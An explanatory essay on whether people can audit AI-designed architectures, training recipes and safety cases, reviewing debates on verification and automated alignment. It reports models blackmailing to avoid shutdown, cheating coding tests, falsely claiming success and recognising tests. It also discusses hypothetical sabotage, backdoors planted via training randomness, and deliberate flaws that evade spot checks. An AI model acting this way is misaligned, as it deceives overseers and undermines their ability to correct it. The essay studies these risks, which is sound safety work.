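# Whether people can understand and audit AI architectures invented by AI

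## What automated research proposes and what people must check

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop other AI systems. An automated research system is one or more AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step) that propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results with little human help. A successor is an AI system produced largely by such work and meant to replace the system that did it. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that this research could lead to an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point.

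People still decide what happens to the products of automated research, but it is unclear how well they can judge them. Suppose a research system delivers a package containing a new language model architecture, a recipe for training it, a table of benchmark results, and a written argument that the trained system is safe to use. Someone who did not have the idea, write the code, or watch the experiments run must then accept or reject the package.

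### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in text, pictures or sound as numbers, multiplies and adds them in many stages, and outputs numbers that represent something useful, such as the most likely next word. The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation, which specifies the operations, their order, and what the network can store along the way. The weights are the numbers the network multiplies by, and no one sets them by hand. To produce the trained system, an algorithm called the optimiser runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

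A network's architecture limits which functions it can compute, but its trained weights determine which one it does compute. For example, a small network has two inputs, *p* and *q*, each either 0 or 1. It computes *a* = max(0, *p* + *q*) and *b* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1), and its output is *a* + *w* × *b*, where *w* is the only weight that training can change. If *w* is −2, the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If *w* is −1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. If *w* is 0, the network counts the ones. The architecture is the same in all three cases, so someone who has read it can't tell which function the network computes without knowing *w*, and large language models have billions of weights.

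The training recipe (the data, the objective or reward, the optimiser and the schedule) picks out one member of the family. In the toy network, *b* is zero unless both inputs are 1. If the training examples leave that case out, the error never depends on *w*, and an optimiser that works from the error alone leaves *w* unchanged. The network then does perfectly on every training example, but its behaviour in the missing case depends on whatever value *w* happened to start with.

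Language models are usually trained in two stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), separates pretraining, which yields a raw model that is good at compressing the information in text, from reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. During reinforcement learning, models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Two systems with the same architecture can therefore differ in much of what a safety reviewer cares about, because it comes from the training recipe.

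### Four items, four kinds of check

Reviewing the architecture is closest to ordinary code review. A reviewer compares the code with the description and looks for known mistakes. One classic mistake in language models is a leak that gives the network the word it is supposed to predict, so the model scores very well but is useless in practice. The reviewer also checks what the design can store and for how long, because a system that carries information from one conversation into the next needs different tests from one that does not.

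The training recipe is harder to read, if only because its data may include more documents than anyone could read in a lifetime. For the reward, a reviewer has to ask what besides the intended behavior would earn it. If a coding model earns its reward whenever a set of tests passes, it can do so by writing a correct program or by tampering with the tests.

People can check a benchmark result by running the benchmark again, and sometimes that is nearly enough. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. If the correctness checks are good, a person can confirm the speed-up by timing the code, without understanding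 how the rewritten code works.

Other results can be reproduced and still mislead. Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a reviewer who repeated the experiment and got 97% again would still have been wrong to count on it at that scale.

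The safety argument, which engineers call a safety case, depends on everything else in the package. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To check it, people must judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and, which is harder, identify what evidence is missing. For the toy network, a safety case could truthfully report a perfect score on every test with at most one input at 1, without covering the case that depends on *w*.

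### What "understanding" can mean

People who disagree about whether humans could understand an AI-made design often mean different things by "understand". It can mean being able to say what the design computes, explain why it works better than the alternatives, or predict what the trained system will do, including in untested situations.

Even when people invent a design, they can know exactly what it computes without knowing why it works or how a model that uses it will behave. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, published *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, a short paper on one layer of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. One of the new layers multiplies its input by two sets of weights, passes one of the results through a smooth curve, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and applies a last set of weights. A programmer can write it in a few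 lines, and anyone with some algebra can say exactly what it computes. It beat the older layer in Shazeer's tests, and many later language models adopted it. Shazeer offered no explanation for why it works and credited "divine benevolence". The formula also doesn't help anyone predict whether a chatbot that contains the layer will flatter its users.

Researchers can also predict a result without explaining it. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text, can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This forecast of overall strength is useful to a laboratory deciding what to build, but it doesn't cover how the model will behave.

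Reviewing the package takes all three abilities, but different parts rely on different ones. Reading the architecture mostly takes the ability to say what it computes. Trusting that a benchmark gain from a small experiment will hold in a large model takes either some grasp of why the design works or the money to test it at full size. Checking the safety argument requires predicting how the model will behave. It seems quite possible for a reviewer to understand the code but be unable to assess the safety argument, and a debate about whether "the design" is understandable obscures that difference.

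An audit is an independent examination that ends in a verdict on whether a design, an experiment or a model is sound. The stopwatch test shows that reaching a verdict does not always require understanding. An engineer who understands a design thoroughly may still be unable to audit it, either because they helped to build it and so are not independent, or because they cannot see the training data.

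An auditor also has to decide whether to look for honest errors or for sabotage, meaning flaws that an AI system puts into research on purpose. The same line of code could be either. If code leaks the answers to a network, the fix is the same whether the leak was accidental or deliberate, but a deliberate leak gives the auditor reason to distrust everything else from the same source.

Spot checks are also more likely to reveal that a project contains scattered honest errors than to catch a single deliberate flaw. Suppose a project contains 1,000 code changes and a reviewer examines a random 100 of them closely enough to recognise any flaw. If 50 changes contain honest errors scattered at random, the reviewer should find about five, and the chance of finding none is roughly half of one per cent. If there is only one deliberate flaw, the reviewer has a 90% chance of never looking at it. The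 chance of missing it is presumably even higher in practice, because a saboteur would pick a flaw that is hard to recognise on sight.

### How much of the research AI already does

By late 2026 the whole package is still hypothetical, but AI systems do much of the work that would go into one. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, though that figure counts running time and is a poor measure of output. Agents also still needed help. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

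OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published in November, measured how coding agents were speeding up the company's research and where their performance remained uneven. Its measures of output included lines of code changed and experiments run. OpenAI had warned in September that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

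In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records and graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Claude also did the grading, with one instance studying how staff did each task and a separate one assigning the level. The estimate could still be right, but Claude's role in the grading makes it slightly awkward evidence about whether people can check what AI produces.

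Google DeepMind was more reserved. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and described some components as becoming automated while humans remained involved. The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The apparent conflict may be partly a matter of vocabulary, because that article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much lower bar than Anthropic's successor built with full autonomy.

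METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the basis for METR's conclusion.

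In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) objects that such measurements favour problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. They coped with the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else, including noticing that an approach had failed. The laboratories' accounts are fairly consistent with this. OpenAI found that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and said that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Anthropic expects people's role to narrow towards review, and warns that review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

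### Why a change of paradigm would be the hardest case

Most changes that reviewers see today are incremental. Anthropic describes ordinary progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart. Incremental changes are easier to review because the reviewer knows what the previous version did and can concentrate on the difference.

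A change of paradigm removes that advantage. Some safety researchers worry about a move from language models to brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn and plan using algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Many of the current tools for checking AI systems are designed for language models. For example, pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, so reviewers couldn't use it to compare a system that learned some other way with its predecessors. If the system kept learning while in use, as brains do, its weights would change after testing and the results might no longer apply. Reviewers would also lack the practical knowledge that comes from years of watching one kind of system go wrong, such as which scores are too good to be true or where leaks usually occur.

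A new paradigm could have a simpler design than the Transformer, and a reviewer might then be able to work out in an afternoon what it computes. But experience matters most for predicting what the trained system will do, and nobody would have experience with the first system of its kind.

It is hard to say how soon AI might invent a new paradigm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's methods can produce an AI with the judgement to choose research directions, and without that judgement an AI-made paradigm looks less likely. But Anthropic also suggests that if current progress stalls, restarting it might take a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the Transformer. Laboratories would then have the strongest reason to accept an unfamiliar design, even though their reviewers would have the least to compare it with.

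## The case that people can check designs they could not invent

People often judge things they could not have made. Airlines choose between jet engines, and a mathematician may need only a week to check a proof that took someone else years to find. On the most optimistic view of AI-made AI, people can review a new architecture in much the same way, because checking an idea takes less work than finding it. The design is short enough to read, and reviewers can train it again to measure the claimed gains. If they still miss something serious, the failure will appear while it is small enough to fix.

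The safety argument depends more on early warning than on the other three premises, because neither a good score nor readable code shows that a system is safe.

### Checking against finding

The clearest examples of answers that are much easier to check than to find come from mathematics. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

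Jan Leike, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), extends the principle to research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike concluded that AI systems could produce most alignment research while people evaluate it. Leike added that if evaluation were not easier, human research would struggle too, because someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else that the solution worked.

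Leike's main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that tested how consistently its committees judged papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections, so the 77% figure is weaker evidence than it first appears.

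Leike also listed exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture than to work out what an encrypted file contains. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that the principle only needs to hold for the things people want to check, and that it does hold for academic research, including alignment.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks much of the principle's appeal comes from a biased choice of examples. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he argued that the intuition comes from NP, a class of problems defined, roughly, as those whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

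Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that someone who asks for a halting program and can't tell whether the one they get halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Wentworth answered that this is little protection against an adversary, who would look for a program that fools the checker. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Christiano thought that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching cheats. Other AI systems could also search for flaws, leaving people to confirm the ones they report. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

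Christiano's reply is a better argument that people can reject bad designs than that they can approve good ones. Another participant in the exchange objected that people could confirm and fix every reported flaw without establishing that none remain. The disagreement matters because delegation is broadly viable if verification is generally easy, as Wentworth wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*.

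Rejecting every design the reviewer cannot follow also means losing some that would have worked. Leike accepts this loss for alignment research. If a model's code relies on an unexplained intuition that some number is prime, people should throw the code out, even though the intuition may be right. Leike thought such losses would be acceptable for an automated alignment researcher because it would not compete directly with other products. A laboratory would find it harder to accept losing a better architecture for its main product.

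### What a second training run settles

Experts are bad at telling from a description whether a machine-learning idea will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, on pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The researchers predicted which idea in each pair had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, spending about nine minutes on each judgement.

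A majority vote of the five experts was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about the same as chance. Even when Wen and colleagues picked the best-scoring expert on each topic after seeing the results, accuracy reached only 60%. Their system, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search, was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Off-the-shelf models did no better than chance.

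The experts judged only 45 pairs, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. They also worked from summaries, without code or trial runs. Even so, the study gives reason not to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues noted was similar to agreement among NeurIPS reviewers, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. Conference reviewers have an advantage over these experts because they see a paper's results instead of having to forecast them.

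Wen and colleagues could mark the experts' answers only because other researchers had already run the experiments, and a reviewer with enough computing power can likewise run experiments on a finished design. The study is evidence against approving an architecture because it looks promising, but not against approving one because it did well in a fair test. Better forecasts could still help reviewers choose which tests to run. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a larger set of idea pairs taken from public leaderboards.

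To test a new design fairly, reviewers need their own evaluation code, because rerunning the code they received will reproduce any mistake in it, including leaked answers. They also need to give the old design the same data, computing budget and tuning as the new one. Wen and colleagues similarly compared ideas only within the same paper, because results from different papers may differ due to their settings.

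Chance also makes it hard to tell which design is better. Suppose the new architecture scores 71.0 on a benchmark and the old one 70.2, and that retraining either from a different random start typically moves its score by about one point. One run of each is then weak evidence that the new one is better. Each design would need about 13 runs before a gap of 0.8 was twice its standard error. That many runs may be affordable for a small network, but hardly for one that is very expensive to train even once.

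Once reviewers have done all this, they know which design scores higher at that size, with that data, on those benchmarks, but not whether the gain will hold in a much larger model. The gain that Anthropic's agents achieved did not carry over cleanly. Reviewers can train the design at several sizes, predict the next result and check the prediction, though each check takes more compute than the last. They also measure only what someone thought to test. A design could win on four benchmarks out of five and also make the trained system more willing to deceive its users, and the results would not show it.

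### How far reading the design goes

Reading a design can reveal some of what benchmarks miss, such as whether a network can store information between conversations. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argued that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. This argument depends on the researcher being at human level. Leike also wrote that current methods will not work the same way once people no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks.

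Training code is harder to check by reading than an architecture is. In an example from Leike's 2022 essay, a malicious AI system plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, by controlling only the randomness used in training. An evaluator who did not know this was possible would miss the flaw. Reviewers also can't test code by running it if they suspect that running it is dangerous. Leike allowed that rewriting the code from scratch might then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

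If an architecture is short, a reviewer can realistically rebuild the network from its written description and train that version, so anything hidden in the original code no longer matters. But no one can rewrite a training set of several billion documents by hand.

### From numbers to arguments

In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike separated crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, which might not have a single correct answer. His examples of fuzzy tasks include deciding which of two replies is less offensive and deciding whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long task. For now, companies can pay people to answer such questions, but Leike expects some to become too hard for people.

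*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies his distinction to research. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can verify success and experts reliably agree. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. The difficult cases are hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed.

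Leike reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though much of its 2025 research focused on supervising capable models on them. He counts alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, but thinks people can make much of it measurable. They can score methods by how much of a performance gap each one recovers, write detailed marking criteria and revise them when models find loopholes, or have AI systems repeat the most interesting experiments many times. This makes research easier to check, as long as the measure reflects what people care about. Leike accepts that people can't optimise any such measure indefinitely.

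In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research aims to improve a clear quantitative measure, such as how well a model predicts text. In ordinary empirical science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are fuzzier, but people can use each interpretation to make predictions and test them, and sometimes they can check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they don't get to see the answer afterwards.

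Carlsmith expects evaluation to get harder when there are fewer outside checks. He thinks people have a good record of judging empirical science and a much weaker one in conceptual fields, where disagreements last far longer. He sees the same pattern within science. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments, so their work is harder to evaluate.

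A new architecture falls mostly at the easy end of this scale. A reviewer can measure whether it predicts text as well as the old design with a fifth less computing power, and can use ordinary scientific methods to investigate whether the saving will hold at 100 times the size. A training recipe is harder to check. A reviewer can measure its benchmark gains, but to find out whether its reward also teaches the model to cheat, they have to guess what cheating would look like and design experiments to catch it.

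A safety argument may include numbers, such as how often the model lied in tests, and experiments that explain them, but someone still has to decide whether good results make the system safe enough to use. Carlsmith treats that decision as at least partly conceptual because it means combining different kinds of evidence into a single estimate of risk. People checking a colleague's argument also usually have reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith notes that evidence of such good faith may be harder to get about an AI.

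Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He thinks people may be able to build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances. They could start by automating empirical research, which they can evaluate fairly well, and use it to test better ways of judging conceptual work. This order is sensible, but it requires a laboratory to wait for the results before relying on arguments it can't yet check.

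### Whether failures come early enough

If a reviewer can't fully check a safety argument, the optimistic view holds only if the argument's mistakes appear early and do limited damage. Leike's case for iteration depends on this condition. In his account, researchers start with a system that roughly works and a measure of whether each change improves it, and they correct their mistakes as they go.

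Recent models give this some support. Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests and that OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations. Most of the early models were also willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with training data and rewards aimed at this kind of behaviour, and its tests have found essentially none of it since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which could make these results look too good, but Leike's best guess is that this had a fairly small effect. He expects automated researchers to arrive through many small improvements, giving people time to adapt their safeguards.

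But the failures that are easiest to see may not be typical. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Some failures may also appear too late for tests to catch. Leike's 2022 essay describes a hypothetical AI system that designs a drug but can't explain why it works. Human trials could reveal immediate harm, but not side effects that develop very slowly.

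Even a failure that appears quickly is useful only if people can survive it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company training an AI to make money can start with a virtual trading account and move on to a real one, where a mistake costs money but the company learns from it. A direct test of alignment would be to release a very powerful system and see whether it caused a catastrophe. Safer tests are less direct. They measure, for example, how the system behaves in a simulation or whether its research looks good to human judges. Bowkis and colleagues draw the same contrast between alignment and other sciences, where later work often corrects errors that reviewers missed.

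Much therefore depends on whether each generation of AI is similar enough to the last for people to learn from the earlier one's failures. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) argued that capabilities should grow fairly smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation without taking too large a leap. Byrnes replied that the absence of a sharp break so far is no reason to expect that one will never come.

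Such a break could happen with a new architecture. Developers would presumably train small versions first, and many faults would appear in those. But if a dangerous behaviour required abilities that only the full-sized system had, developers would get no warning of it from the small versions.

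## The case that human review will miss the errors that matter

If a dangerous behaviour doesn't show up in small models, the decision to use the full-sized one depends on the written safety case and the people who check it. Bowkis and colleagues, who work on alignment at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that AI agents could produce a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system even if none of them meant any harm, and that human reviewers could approve it after checking it at length.

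### A failure without a saboteur

The argument starts from a plan that several AI safety researchers have proposed in some form. People build a research agent and confirm that it isn't scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of the agent then work with human researchers to study its successor. If the evidence looks good enough, the successor takes over and starts work on the generation after it. People hand over more of the research each time, hoping that if each step up in ability is small, the current agent can do the research needed for the next one.

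At each step people need what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. It could be a safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. The estimate has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that of the systems given a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 are.

The plan would fail if the first agent was scheming all along and sabotaged the research. It would also fail if nobody found a way to make the successor safe, though people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and examine the case where the agents aren't scheming and the research seems to have succeeded, but the assessment is wrong. The agents in this case may still commit isolated misconduct, such as gaming a test, which Bowkis and colleagues don't count as scheming.

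Their next premise is that a safety assessment depends on tasks that are hard to supervise, and they single out two. The first is judging how much indirect measurements reveal about a powerful system. Testing its alignment directly is too dangerous, so researchers measure substitutes, such as how honestly the system answers test questions or whether a technique works on a weaker model. The second is combining many results into one estimate when they may share a weakness. A safety assessment can therefore be wrong even if every paper in it is right, because someone combined the results badly.

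Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that people are bad at such judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium for light to travel through, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. An agent that learns from human judgements will learn their flaws too, and a second human reviewer is likely to have the same blind spots as the first.

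Current models make errors on hard work. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and two figures that AI companies published in April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that a model can mislead people without a long-term plan to do so, but they are weak evidence that people will be fooled, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and could dismiss any claim of success. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

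### What survives a reviewer's approval

Human researchers also make errors that go undetected, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think AI will make the problem worse: agents are trained to win human approval, they make different mistakes from people, they may use arguments people can't follow, they produce a lot of work, and errors in their results are likely to be correlated.

Training for reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a body of research contains 100 conspicuous flaws and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 92 and miss 28. Now suppose that training cuts the conspicuous flaws to 10 but leaves all 20 subtle ones, because reviewers rarely penalised them. Reviewers find 11 and miss 19. The research has improved, and reviewers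 miss fewer flaws than before. But if they assumed the old ratio of missed to found flaws, they would expect to have missed only about three.

So even if this kind of training creates no new errors, it can make a clean review less informative. Bowkis and colleagues think it could also make errors harder to spot over time, which would be worse.

Something similar could happen with a new architecture. Suppose reviewers always check whether the old and new designs had the same training data, but seldom check how carefully the research system tuned each one. Training the system on their approval will eliminate unequal data but not unequal tuning. It might even encourage unequal tuning, since a poorly tuned old design makes the new one look better and reviewers like large gains. This could happen even if the system never identified the unequal tuning as a flaw.

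Reviewers also rely on knowing how people go wrong, and agents may go wrong differently. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", from which the model could infer that it is being tested. Anyone who noticed the name would see the problem, but file names are an odd thing to have to check. Other clues would be much harder to notice. Language models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from small details, so a successor might recognise its predecessor's writing in a test scenario and work out that the situation isn't real, even if a reviewer had read every line and found nothing wrong.

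In both of these cases, people could probably understand the flaw once someone pointed it out. They might not be able to understand a flaw in a safety argument built on concepts that no person has, or on patterns that an agent learned from more data than anyone could read. Leike would reject work that people can't follow. But if every workable safety argument for a superintelligent system depended on such concepts or patterns, reviewers following that rule could approve nothing. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, because nobody has yet had to judge an argument like this about a superintelligent system.

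Errors would spread further if agents also chose the measures of success. In Anthropic's work on weak supervisors, people devised the score that the agents were trying to raise. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to devise such scores themselves eventually, and any hidden flaw in one would affect all the research that relied on it. A change of paradigm could make this happen sooner. If pretraining loss did not apply to a new kind of system, someone would have to invent a replacement, and the research system that designed the architecture would be an obvious candidate to do it.

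### Ten papers and one assumption

Another example with invented numbers illustrates the problem of combining evidence. A reviewer initially thinks a successor is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then reads ten research papers about it. Each paper is certain to be favourable if the successor is safe, and has a one-half chance of being favourable if it is unsafe. All ten are favourable.

If the papers are independent, an unsafe successor would produce this result with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. A safe one would always produce it, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the successor is safe.

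But suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how such systems work, and that this assumption has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten papers will be favourable whether the successor is safe or not. The chance that an unsafe successor gets ten favourable papers is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/1,024, or just over 0.2, and the odds that the successor is safe fall to about 5 to 1. The probability that it is unsafe has risen from about one in a thousand to about one in six, although the reviewer has read the same papers.

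| Favourable papers | Odds of safety if independent | Odds of safety with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

After the first few papers, more of the same kind hardly help, but a different kind of evidence does. If five of the ten papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently had a 20% chance of being false, the odds would be about 20 to 1.

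Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, in which ten papers all depend on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like people. The theory is about language models, so it might stop applying if a research system replaced the language model with something closer to brain-like AGI. All ten papers would then lose their force at once. The same could happen if a successor learned to manipulate its own training and the papers had assumed that it couldn't.

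Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one agent also share weights and training data, so if one copy overlooks a possibility, the others probably will too. The people reviewing the work have biases in common as well, and may all miss the same errors.

Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others may not show up even if a reviewer compares every pair of papers. Similarly, if someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

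Engineers who write safety cases can draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another and use it in their calculations. This helps with the dependencies they know about. A reviewer could also ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, which would simplify the calculation but require trusting the agent's choice.

One reader of the paper compared the problem to the pricing of bundled mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how often loans would default together. Each model was sound given its assumptions, but they all failed once prices fell. The reader doubted that better methods of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the framing.

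### More work than people can read

AI agents can also produce more research than people have time to check. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus shows that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. From July to September, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If the time available for review had stayed the same, code that would have had an hour of review in 2024 would now get 80 seconds.

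Montoro (2026) pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic doesn't specify what it counts as a contribution. In June, Anthropic had reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The two figures use different baselines, so they don't show that output grew more than fivefold over the summer. Engineers may not need to read all of the code closely, but it would be surprising if they were reading each line as carefully as they did in 2024.

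According to Europa Press, Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that data on its own pace of development arrive late, so it may not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it has happened. Anthropic also wrote that it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

Haste matters because people tend to rely too much on the output of automated systems, which is known as automation bias. Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers under pressure to get through large quantities of AI-generated work will be even less likely to catch mistakes, and they cite a 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. That review, published in a medical informatics journal about a decade before chatbots became common, is reasonable evidence that the bias exists, but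 it can't show how strong the bias is among machine-learning researchers reading the work of AI agents.

A more direct test would be to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs, without telling them about the faults, and see what they catch. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we would have little reason to expect them to find complicated ones. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper, describes a plan for such an experiment. The researcher who proposed the plan now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. The post also predicts that handing research over to AI could seem fine at first and make people complacent, which sounds plausible but is still only a prediction.

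A long safety case also makes the problem of shared assumptions worse. A reviewer with ten papers can at least question the assumptions in each one. With a thousand experiments on a new architecture, most reviewers would have to rely on a summary, probably written by an agent.

### Whether later work would expose the errors

Much of this could be said of human research. Researchers write to please reviewers and follow fashions, and science has made progress anyway. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and credit iteration, in which later work corrects earlier mistakes. Iteration works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Even with iteration, a field can become less reliable for a while, and the people in it may not be able to tell.

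They reply that safety research lacks the safe feedback this process needs. A laboratory may act on an overly optimistic assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

The reply is much stronger for some parts of a research system's package than for others. If the claimed efficiency of a new architecture isn't real, the next large training run will probably reveal it, and the laboratory will have wasted some money. A laboratory can also recover from many faults in a trained system's behaviour. But the reply seems right for the safety case of a system that could do irreversible damage, because a laboratory can't plan to learn from a mistake there.

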